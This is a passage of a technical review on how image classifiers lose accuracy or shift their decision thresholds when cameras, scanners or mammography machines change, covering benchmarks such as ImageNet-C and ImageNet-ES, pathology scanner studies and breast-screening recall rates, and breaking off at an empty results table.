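MNIST-C applies 15 alterations to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Some imitate flaws in image capture, such as shot noise and motion blur. Others rotate, shear, scale or shift the digit, draw a zigzag or dotted line across it, or reduce it to its edges. Scanning might rotate a page slightly, but it would not add a zigzag line.

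Eastwood and colleagues trained a five-layer network on clean digits and tested it on these images without adaptation. Average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 86.2%. Most of the alterations did little harm, but fog reduced accuracy to 30.1% and shifting the digit reduced it to 64.6%. They also report averages that exclude the shifted digits, because keeping the classifier head fixed no longer makes sense for those images. This is some evidence that geometric changes can fall outside the functional definition.

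MNIST-C has only ten classes and fairly mild alterations, so several adaptation methods did well on it and the results barely distinguished them. EMNIST-DA was built as a harder test. It applies 13 shifts to EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten characters. The shifts were chosen to give a wide range of accuracies before adaptation, and several greatly reduce accuracy but are simple in principle to undo.

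The accuracy an unadapted classifier loses is a poor guide to how much information the new images have lost. The "inverse" shift is the clearest case. It swaps black and white by replacing each value $x$ with $1-x$, and applying it again restores the original perfectly. The same type of network, trained on clean characters, got only 5.6% right under this shift, compared with 78.5% under shot noise, which destroys information.

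Accuracy averaged 29.5% across all 13 shifts, down from 89.4% on clean characters. Before adaptation, it was 2.3% on "grass", about what random guessing among 47 classes would give, and 3.8% on "sky". Eastwood and colleagues call "sky" the most severe shift because it had the lowest accuracy after a simple adjustment of the network.

Five of the shifts, including sky and grass, recolour the character and its background separately. A change of camera does not do this, because it requires knowing which pixels belong to the character. Accuracy averages 11.3% on these five shifts and 40.9% on the other eight. The overall average of 29.5% therefore exaggerates the harm from changes that a camera could plausibly cause, though 40.9% is still less than half of the original accuracy.

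### Accuracy and calibration before adaptation

Eastwood and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, a common small network, on the two CIFAR sets, using 19 corruptions (the original 15 and four extra). The table gives the averages for all four test sets, with ECE in percentage points.

| Test set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Clean ECE | ECE after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | 99.5% | 86.2% | 0.3 | 7.2 |
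| EMNIST-DA | 89.4% | 29.5% | 2.3 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 95.3% | 57.8% | 2.4 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 76.4% | 36.4% | 4.8 | 19.4 |

On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 91.4% under brightness changes but fell to 32.3% under contrast changes and 27.7% under Gaussian noise. All three corruptions imitate changes in how an image is recorded, so accuracy can vary widely with the type of recording change.

Under Gaussian noise, the network classified 28% of images correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 57.6 points. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 85%. Anyone who relied on the confidence scores to catch bad predictions would have missed many.

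A less accurate network can be better calibrated. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-100-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but so was the ECE. By the same reasoning, the network's average confidence was also lower on CIFAR-100-C, at about 56% compared with 86% on CIFAR-10-C.

These 2021 results show how badly a classifier can fail on corrupted images when it was trained only on clean ones. They come from small networks and don't predict how a large model trained on images from the web would perform.

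### Results for newer models

Recent large models do much better on ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 vision models and found that average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60%, with little decline at higher severities for the large models. They suspect that much of this performance comes from having seen similar images in training. The web images used to train such models include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones, and a search of LAION, a huge collection of web images, readily turned up examples that resembled the corruptions.

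A researcher who wants to know how a model handles something entirely new therefore learns little from ImageNet-C, but somebody replacing a camera may not care why the model tolerates blur, as long as it does. The substitute that Li and colleagues propose is less useful to that person because its six distortions include mosaics, stickers and geometric shapes laid over the picture. Li and colleagues deliberately made the distortions artificial to keep them unlike anything on the web.

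Some web-trained models still perform poorly on corrupted images, despite their familiarity with such corruptions. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, averaged only 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 55.0% under brightness changes, 17.6% under contrast changes and 13.0% under Gaussian noise.

This result differs from the 60% reported by Li and colleagues partly because the tests were different. Many of their models had further training on ImageNet, and for the comparison with their own benchmark they merged ImageNet classes into 16 broad groups, which makes the task easier. Still, 13% under noise is hard to reconcile with the idea that ImageNet-C no longer challenges web-trained models.

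Averages can also hide changes in models that answer questions about images. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests 13 such models with 19 corruptions. It notes that answers to many standard questions hardly change under corruption, so it keeps questions whose answers are sensitive to corruption. It also measures how the probabilities of the answer options change, because a model may give the same answer with much less certainty. Selecting questions this way makes differences between models easier to see, but it probably also makes corruption look more harmful than it is for ordinary questions.

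### What altering a finished picture leaves out

The corruption code adds an independent random number to every colour value of a finished picture. In a camera, noise enters before demosaicing, when each photodiode has recorded only one colour. If the noise at each photodiode has a standard deviation of 0.08 and the camera estimates a missing green value by averaging four neighbours, the noise in that estimate has a standard deviation of $0.08/\sqrt{4} = 0.04$. Nearby estimates share some neighbours, so their errors are similar and the noise forms small blotches instead of fine speckle. White balance then amplifies the noise more in some colours, and noise reduction removes part of it along with fine detail. A classifier could classify images with ImageNet-C's speckle correctly and still fail on a phone's smeared textures, or the reverse.

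The corruptions also do not model the loss of light. For each colour value $x$, the shot noise code draws a random count with average $c\,x$ and divides it by $c$, which falls from 60 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. With $c = 3$ and results above 1 set to 1, every value becomes 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The result is as coarse as a picture taken in near darkness but roughly as bright as the original. A real camera in the dark would lengthen the exposure or raise the ISO, and might still return a dark image. None of the 15 corruptions imitates underexposure, and the brightness corruption only makes pictures brighter.

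The brightness corruption also changes colour differently from real overexposure. Suppose an orange pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. At severity 5, the corruption raises the largest value to its limit and scales the others with it, giving 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, which is the same orange but brighter. If a sensor received twice as much light, and its values were proportional to the light, red would stop at 1.0 while green and blue doubled to 0.8 and 0.4, turning the pixel yellowish. A classifier of skin or tissue, for which small colour differences matter, would receive quite different information in the two cases.

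ImageNet-C has no corruptions that imitate other common equipment changes, such as a different white balance, stronger sharpening or another focal length. Its defocus blur is equally strong across the whole frame, although a real lens blurs objects according to their distance. The test also applies one corruption at a time, whereas a new phone changes colour, noise and sharpness together.

Corruptions are still useful for finding fragile images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, found that they help predict which images a classifier will get wrong after someone rephotographs them from a screen or print. This does not establish that a model with a better corruption score will do better with a real camera.

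*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) generates altered pictures with an image generator instead of computing them from a formula. Small add-on networks control, for example, how much snow appears, and the snow can settle on the object as real snow does. The benchmark includes 14 weather and style changes at five strengths. In tests of more than 40 classifiers, the ranking depended on both the type of change and its strength, which a single average such as the mCE would hide.

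The generator can also spoil the object, so an automatic filter has to remove pictures that no longer show the right class. In a check against human labels, the filter caught 88% of these pictures but also discarded 12% of the good ones. A more basic limitation for simulating equipment changes is that the method covers weather and artistic style, not sensors or image processing. The pictures look more realistic than those in ImageNet-C, but the plain contrast formula is closer to how a software update changes a camera's images.

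## Accuracy when the camera or scanner really changes

A picture with half the contrast can look almost as clear to a person, yet part of a neural network may stop responding to it. The first layers of a classifier contain many small filters, each of which responds to a simple pattern. One of the simplest is an edge filter, which subtracts the brightness of a pixel from that of its right-hand neighbour. The network then typically subtracts a learned threshold $t$ and replaces negative results with zero, so weak edges have no effect on later layers:

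$$a = \max(0,\ x_{\text{right}} - x_{\text{left}} - t)$$

Suppose the threshold is 80 and a new camera halves every difference in brightness.

| In the picture | Old difference | Old signal $a$ | New difference | New signal $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint texture | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Outline of an object | 120 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Edge of a dark shadow | 200 | 120 | 100 | 20 |

The signal from the outline disappears and the signal from the shadow shrinks to a sixth. Amplifying the signals afterwards would not restore the outline, because its value is now zero, the same as for a blank wall. If stronger sharpening instead doubles the differences, the faint texture reaches 100, and later layers receive a signal of 20 where they had always received zero.

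A real network has many filters with different thresholds, so the prediction may not change when one stops responding. A filter can also keep responding, but to something other than the feature it learned to detect. Eastwood and colleagues examined a network trained on white characters against black, in which one first-layer filter had learned to detect horizontal edges. On pink characters against green, the filter responded to similar patterns of light and dark colours, but these no longer marked horizontal edges.

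### Photographs of a screen

Baek and colleagues measured how such changes affect accuracy when a real camera takes the pictures. They built their dataset, ImageNet-ES, from 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 classes. They showed each picture on a large screen in a dark room and photographed it with two ceiling lamps on and with them off. In each lighting, they used 64 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture for the 1,000 validation pictures and 27 for the 1,000 test pictures. They also took five auto-exposure shots of each picture in each lighting, for a total of 202,000 photographs.

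The table gives accuracy on the test half. "Best" is the manual setting with the highest accuracy, and identifying it requires labels. OpenCLIP was trained on web pictures and their captions, and DINOv2 on pictures without labels.

| Model | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
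| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 54 percentage points under auto exposure, mostly because of the exposure settings. The best manual setting gave 80.1% with the same screen and camera, so photographing a screen accounts for roughly six points of the loss at most. With the lamps on, ResNet-50's accuracy was 79.0% for the five best settings and 4.5% for the five worst. Switching the lamps on or off changed the accuracy of four models by 2.4 to 4.4 points under auto exposure, but by up to 18.2 points at a fixed manual setting.

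Auto exposure surprisingly did worse than the average manual setting for three of these five models, even though some manual settings leave the picture nearly unreadable. Baek and colleagues attribute this to auto exposure being tuned for human viewers. The scene probably matters too, because a bright screen in a dark room is unlike most of what people photograph. A camera that does badly there may do much better in daylight. The 32.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy an ordinary classifier loses on an ordinary camera.

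ImageNet-ES varies a camera's settings but not its make or model. Its photos show images displayed on a flat screen, which cannot reproduce how light falls on a solid object.

Baek and colleagues then tested whether digitally altered training pictures prepare a classifier for real changes in exposure. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the original pictures from the validation half. For some versions, they also used pictures with simple colour changes, or with the much stronger alterations made by AugMix and DeepAugment. For others, they replaced half of the training pictures with photographs of the screen, leaving out the unrecognisable ones.

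| Training pictures | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, resizing and flips only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With simple and strong alterations | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With real recaptures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With all alterations and real recaptures | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The strong alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. The loss is small, so it is safer to conclude that the alterations did not help on ImageNet-ES than that they did harm. Either way, someone who chose the classifier with the higher ImageNet-C score would have gained no accuracy with this camera. Real recaptures added 6.2 points, but they came from the same camera, screen and room as the test pictures, so the gain would probably be smaller with other equipment.

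Strong alterations may still help when they are used throughout a model's training and not just during a brief fine-tuning. A ResNet-50 trained from the start with both AugMix and DeepAugment, and on a larger training set, scored 53.3% under auto exposure, 21 points more than the plain version. Baek and colleagues did not separate the effect of the alterations from that of the extra data.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

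Accuracy drops sharply on ImageNet-ES under extreme settings. It differs much less between ordinary phones on automatic settings, and the harm is easy to miss. In the phone experiment by Cidon and colleagues, accuracy barely differed between phones, yet about 15% of the pictures got a correct label on one phone and a wrong one on another.

The 1,537 pictures showed water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. The phones stood on one mount in front of a screen, behind light-blocking curtains, and an app took each photo once the right picture was showing. People then checked the predictions by hand and accepted overlapping labels, such as "red wine" for a bottle of red wine, so sloppy labelling is unlikely to explain the disagreements.

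A little arithmetic shows why average accuracy hides them. Suppose two phones, A and B, photograph the same $N$ pictures. The classifier is right only with phone A on $b$ of them and only with phone B on $c$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_A - \text{accuracy}_B = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{instability} = \frac{b+c}{N}$$

For example, if 100 things are photographed with both phones, the classifier might be right on 54 with both, 8 only with A, 7 only with B, and 31 with neither. Its accuracy is 62% with A and 61% with B, yet 15 of its predictions change between right and wrong. The mistakes introduced by switching phones nearly cancel out those removed, so comparing the two averages shows almost no difference. Finding the changes requires photographing the same things with both phones and comparing the predictions for each pair of pictures.

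The 15% counts every picture that was classified correctly from at least one of the five phones and incorrectly from at least one other. This share grows with the number of phones, so it is not the chance that swapping one phone for another changes whether a picture is classified correctly. Between a Samsung and an iPhone, instability was about 7% after Cidon and colleagues had fine-tuned the network on the Samsung photos. The network had low confidence on most unstable pictures, whether its answer was right or wrong. This is consistent with the pictures lying close to the boundary between two classes, where any small difference can change the result.

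Cidon and colleagues reduced the disagreement by penalising the network during training when it produced different features for two versions of a picture. With matching iPhone photos as the second version, instability fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. With ten iPhone photos per class, it fell to 4.2%. With no iPhone photos, random changes to hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality reduced it to 5.1%, or to 4.5% when training compared predictions instead of features. Digital alterations worked better here than on ImageNet-ES, perhaps because the phones differed mainly in colour processing and compression, which software can imitate, and not in how much light reached the sensor. The test covered only five classes and one pair of phones.

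### Moving a tumour detector to other hospitals

The lymph node slides in CAMELYON17 come from five Dutch medical centres. A widely used version contains 455,954 patches of 96 by 96 pixels, according to *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026). The task is to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour tissue. Eastwood and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on patches from one medical centre, where it reached 99.3% accuracy. It averaged 55.8% on patches from the other four, where guessing would give about 50%.

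Some of this drop may come from the patients rather than the equipment. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) split the drop for simpler classifiers on the same data into a part due to a change in the images, $P(X)$, and a part due to a change in the label given the image, $P(Y \mid X)$, and attributed most of it to the images. Different labelling habits are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but this split does not separate the effect of a new scanner from that of a new stain or a different mix of patients, since each changes $P(X)$.

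Normalisation layers inside the network rescale the filters' responses using averages and spreads recorded during training. Eastwood and colleagues replaced only these stored numbers, using unlabelled images from the target hospital. Average accuracy rose to 84.0%, recovering 28 of the 44 lost points. This adjustment can undo an overall change in colour or contrast, but it cannot train the network to recognise unfamiliar tumours. Staining and scanning therefore probably caused more than half of the drop. The estimate is rough because a different mix of tissue also changes the averages, and the cause of the remaining loss is unknown.

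Nor does it separate the stain from the scanner. For that, researchers scan the same slides on several machines, as in *SCORPION* (2025), a dataset of 480 tissue samples with five scans each. Patients and stain stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the scanner. Two medical systems passed tests of this kind with hardly any loss:

- *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* tested a system that predicts a lung cancer biomarker from slides. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks. One hospital group rescanned its slides, and the system's AUC was 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on the three scanners. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
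- *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* tested a program that outlines tumours, on one group of patients' slides from five scanners. The average overlap with the correct outline (the Dice score) stayed between 82.9% and 84.6%.

Other models did lose accuracy. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used 112 cases of sarcoma (a cancer of bone and soft tissue) and similar-looking conditions. One hospital stained all the slides, and the researchers scanned them on three machines. For each of several foundation models, they trained one classifier per scanner, then tested all the classifiers on scans from one machine. When the training scans came from a different machine than the test scans, accuracy dropped noticeably for CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and an ordinary ResNet-50, but stayed steady for TITAN and UNI-v2.

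Changing only the scanner therefore seems to reduce accuracy by far less than the 44 points lost on CAMELYON17, at least for models with broad training. This agrees with the PLISM retrieval test, where changing the stain altered the features more than changing the scanner did.

A steady AUC does not mean that the features stay the same. Carloni and colleagues found that the features of five foundation models grouped slides by scanner instead of by specimen. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation of how both can be true. Its plot of features from 225 tiles of colorectal cancer forms a cloud of points for each scanner, and the clouds have similar shapes but lie in different places. To a first approximation, a new scanner adds the same offset $d$ to the features $z$ of every tile. A two-class linear head with weights $w$ and constant $k$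 then computes

$$w \cdot (z + d) + k = (w \cdot z + k) + w \cdot d$$

The last term is the same for every tile, so all scores move up or down together. Their order and the AUC do not change, but some scores may cross the threshold at which the system reports a tumour.

### Why MRI, X-ray and CT differ

Repeating a scan takes a patient's time and sometimes exposes them to more radiation, so radiology has no equivalent of putting the same slide into a second scanner. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, instead used seven public datasets that name the scanner's manufacturer. They split each dataset into two groups by manufacturer and trained a network on each group. They tested both networks on new patients from both groups, and repeated everything ten times with different random splits. In 10 of the 13 comparisons in their results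 table, AUC was lower on scans from the group the network had not been trained on.

| Scan | Task | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MRI, prostate | find a tumour | −0.16 |
| MRI, breast | tell advanced from early cancer | −0.03 |
| X-ray, chest | find an enlarged heart | −0.07 |
| CT, kidney | find a tumour | −0.06 |
| CT, lung | tell malignant from benign nodules | −0.04 |
| CT, head and neck | find a tumour | −0.02 |
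| CT, throat | detect a virus linked to the cancer | +0.01 |

The averages were −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues attribute this order to how much each technique's settings vary and how strongly they affect the image. An MRI operator chooses the echo time, repetition time and flip angle, which determine how bright one tissue looks next to another. These choices differ between manufacturers. In X-ray imaging, the energy and angle of the beam vary. CT settings, such as slice thickness, are much more standardised.

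The researchers had rescaled the brightness values of all images to a common mean and spread. This should remove most overall differences in brightness and contrast, like those in the edge-filter example. Rescaling cannot correct an MRI setting that makes a tumour darker than the surrounding tissue instead of brighter, so the explanation for MRI is plausible. Adding random noise to the training images did not help the networks on the other manufacturer's scans, which is unsurprising if the scans differ in tissue contrast.

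The evidence for the ranking itself is limited. MRI comes first only because of the prostate dataset, and the breast result alone would put it close to CT. X-ray's place depends on a single dataset. The patients also differ between the groups, so the scanner may not have caused some of the loss.

The two directions of each comparison also need to be read together. The prostate network trained on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on other manufacturers' scans, no better than guessing. The network trained on the other scans fell only from 0.692 to 0.657 on Siemens scans, but the Siemens scans were probably easier to classify, which would make this network look more robust than it is. The network trained on matching scans beat the mismatched one by 0.134 on Siemens scans and by 0.187 on the other scans, so the mismatch reduced performance in both directions.

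### Larger and newer models

Larger models usually lose less accuracy, but all those tested so far lose some. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the ImageNet-ES experiment with printed pictures instead of a screen, under six kinds of lighting, to create a new set called ImageNet-ES Diverse. Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 34.2% under auto exposure, compared with 90.7% on the original pictures. This time auto exposure did better than the average manual setting, which gave 21.4%. That supports the suspicion that the bright screen was partly why auto exposure did poorly in the first experiment.

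The next table compares the smallest and largest tested versions of each model family on the printed pictures under auto exposure. Size is the number of parameters, the values a network learns in training.

| Family | Smallest version | Accuracy | Largest version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 million | 17.6% | 60 million | 21.9% |
| EfficientNet | 5 million | 21.8% | 12 million | 33.6% |
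| SwinV2 | 28 million | 26.5% | 88 million | 30.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 87 million | 38.8% | 632 million | 45.5% |
| DINOv2 | 90 million | 44.5% | 1.1 billion | 62.8% |

The larger version is better in every family, but size alone explains little of the difference between families. An EfficientNet with 12 million parameters beats a SwinV2 with 88 million, and the smallest DINOv2 nearly matches an OpenCLIP seven times its size. Even the largest DINOv2, which lost only 10 points on the screen pictures, lost 32 on the printed ones.

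Models that match pictures with text also lose accuracy. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a standard version of CLIP without further training. Under auto exposure, its accuracy fell from 87.6% on the originals to 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on the printed pictures. They also tried several methods that analyse altered copies of each test photo. Adding copies with a different hue, saturation and brightness lowered the accuracy of most of these methods, in one case from 55.7% to 49.7% on ImageNet-ES.

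Ramos and colleagues suggest that the way a model learns affects how much it picks up about cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a phone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. For each photo, 47 image models had to find its partner from the other camera among photos of other scenes. This is harder when the photos of other scenes come from the same type of camera as the photo being matched, because they share its look. Some models found the partner less than 85% of the time in that case, but almost every time otherwise.

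Models trained on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, were affected most in this test, and models trained on pictures alone generally showed weaker traces of the camera. Ramos and colleagues think this is because training on pictures alone usually involves drastic changes to colour and framing, which teach a model to ignore such differences. When they trained a captioned-picture model with these changes, its features contained less information about the camera and processing. The test used real cameras and solid objects, so it is more realistic than one based on photographs of a screen, but it measures similarity between features, not classification accuracy.

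In pathology, a similar measure compares the influence of the tissue with that of the hospital. The benchmark PathoROB, which Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, looks at the tiles whose features are most similar to those of a given tile. It counts neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital ($SO$) and neighbours with a different class from the same hospital ($OS$). The robustness index is

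$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

An index of 1 would mean that the hospital never outweighs the tissue class in these comparisons, while an index of 0.5 would mean that the two kinds of neighbour are equally common. The 2026 journal version reports weaknesses in all 20 foundation models it covers. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, the index ranged from 0.47 to 0.86 across seven models. Like CAMELYON17, the index does not separate the effects of stain, scanner and patients.

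*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pathology models on the same slides scanned on different machines. Neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted which models were most robust. The variety of scanners in the training data may matter more. *HERO* (2026) describes a model trained on about 575,000 slides from three scanner platforms. It has the highest PathoROB robustness index, although the models with the closest scores were trained on far more slides.

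Paired images can also improve an existing model without making it much bigger. *Contrastive fine-tuning* trained small add-on modules for the seven models on PLISM tiles, so that the same spot of tissue would get similar features whatever the scanner or stain. Within 200 training steps, the index rose to between 0.84 and 0.91. The researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training, which inflates that result somewhat. They did not use the retrieval test for that decision. On that test, the models found the right tile at least 99% of the time across scanners, including scanners absent from the training, compared with 75% to 98% before.

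## Confidence and decision thresholds after a change

A classifier's scores usually lead to action only when they pass a decision threshold. In breast screening, for example, an AI system scores each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score is high enough. A change of equipment may shift all the scores, so that the system recommends recalling far too many or too few women even though it still ranks them by risk as well as before.

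### Same ranking, different decisions

Suppose a system recalls every woman with a score of at least 0.30, and a new machine adds 0.20 to each score.

| | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy | Cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| New machine | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With the old machine, the system recalls only the two women with cancer. With the new one, it also recalls three healthy women. Both women with cancer still score higher than all the healthy women, so the AUC is 1 with both machines. Raising the threshold to 0.50 restores the original decisions.

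The same holds if the scores move by different amounts, as long as their order stays the same. Let $h$ be an increasing function that turns each old score $s$ into the new one. For a woman with cancer (score $s^+$) and a healthy woman (score $s^-$),

$$P\bigl(h(s^+) > h(s^-)\bigr) = P(s^+ > s^-)$$

so the AUC does not change. The threshold $t$ has to become $h(t)$. Leaving it at $t$ has the same effect as using $h^{-1}(t)$ on the old machine, which in the example means lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10.

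Lowering a threshold raises sensitivity, the share of cancers the system flags, and reduces specificity, the share of healthy women it does not flag. An evaluation that reports only the AUC cannot show either effect.

### The Scottish mammography study

de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, tested a commercial system called Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women. The women had attended routine screening in north-east Scotland between April 2016 and March 2019, so Mia had no influence on their care. Five machines of one model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, had taken the images. Mia's developer, Kheiron, had trained and tested it on equipment from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but had never evaluated it on this model.

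Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at its preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 women in the test set. The screening service had recalled 5.0% of all attendees.

Kheiron then used other images from the same service, with known outcomes, to choose a new threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date. According to information stored with the images, the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates were 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and 23.8% to 38.6% with the new.

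A sudden change in the women's health is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to coincide with the day each machine was upgraded. Mia did not change during the study, and the upgrade did not noticeably affect the radiologists' results. The first human reader recalled 3.8% to 6.9% of women a month before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

Only about 18% of the mammograms were taken after the upgrade, so the single threshold mostly reflected the old software. Kheiron replaced it with two thresholds, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The table gives the results on the test set, which included 303 cancers found at screening.

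| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, a threshold for each software version | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

The new thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall, but would have missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold would have caught. They would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between two screening appointments. Mia would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader.

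The upgrade explains only part of the 48.3%. Even with the old software, the preset threshold was less than half of what this model of machine needed, and the upgrade raised the scores further. The threshold for the new software is less certain than the one for the old software. Only 66 of the 450 screen-detected cancers in the full dataset came from after the upgrade, so Kheiron received 35 extra positive cases to help set it.

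A follow-up study called GEMINI used Mia during routine screening of 10,889 women at the same site in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site paused all hardware and software changes to its machines while the study ran. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating first, but there was no time, so the study used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women at the threshold used for live screening, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The difference could be ordinary variation, or the machines' software could have changed again before the study began. Pausing updates is practical for a seven-month study, but a screening service can hardly do so for years.

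### The same problem in other screening programmes

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system in the background at 12 London screening sites, with thresholds chosen on older images. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. But the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

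After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. They aimed to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, who recalled 4.7% at both services in this second period. Only the service at 6.7% met that target.

New equipment was probably one cause among several. The older images dated from around 2016, and since then the human readers had become more reluctant to recall women and the mix of cases had changed. A comparison within the older images shows the machine's effect more clearly. The system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a Selenia Dimensions, the model in the Scottish study, and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. The two groups of women may also have differed, but the difference in recall is in the same direction as the Scottish result.

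Thresholds can also end up too high. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines. Thresholds chosen on GE images and used on Philips images raised the false positive rate by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Thresholds chosen on Philips images and used on GE images reduced false positives by 39% to 78%, but also the number of cancers found by 13% to 33%. Thresholds that are too high are more dangerous than ones that are too low, because a clinic will notice when its recall rate triples but may see a falling recall rate as an improvement until the missed cancers appear.

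Choosing a threshold for each device helps only to the extent that the scores still rank images correctly. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) examined 22,673 Swiss mammograms that a commercial system had scored from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. A single threshold of 23 for all devices therefore flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images but only 5.0% of the Philips images.

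Separate thresholds of 37, 30 and 16 reduced the overall share of flagged images from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the system flagged two more of the 115 cancers found at screening. On the Philips machines, it still missed 8 of 33 such cancers, down from 12. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images, and suggest that some devices may have to be used without AI. The numbers are small, and they chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which makes separate thresholds look better than they would on new images.

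### Aligning new scores with old ones

The Scottish thresholds relied on women with a confirmed diagnosis. After an upgrade it takes time to collect enough of them, and meanwhile the old threshold stays in use. Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA) needs no diagnoses. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, developed it partly at Kheiron, the company behind Mia. It leaves the model and the threshold alone and changes the scores:

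1. Store the scores that the model gave to a set of images from the source equipment. The images used to choose the threshold will do.
2. Collect the model's scores for recent, unlabelled images from the new equipment.
3. For each set, work out what share of the scores lies at or below each value. Call this share $F_{\text{old}}(s)$ for the stored scores and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ for the recent ones.
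4. Replace every new score with the stored score that has the same rank, drawing straight lines between the known points:

$$s' = F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{new}}(s)\bigr)$$

Suppose a woman scores 0.40 on the new machine, higher than 90% of the recent scores. On the old machine, a score of 0.20 was higher than 90% of scores. UPA therefore changes her score to 0.20. This is below the recall threshold of 0.25, so the system doesn't recall her.

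This amounts to estimating $h$ from the two sets of scores and then undoing it. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC does too. Moving the threshold would correct the decisions just as well, but UPA also restores the original meaning of the other scores, which matters to a radiologist who reads the scores themselves.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to find breast cancer and chose the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity were equal on images from a Hologic machine. They tested it on images from three other manufacturers' machines, and tested a second network on lymph node slides from two new hospitals in CAMELYON17. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

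| Images | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
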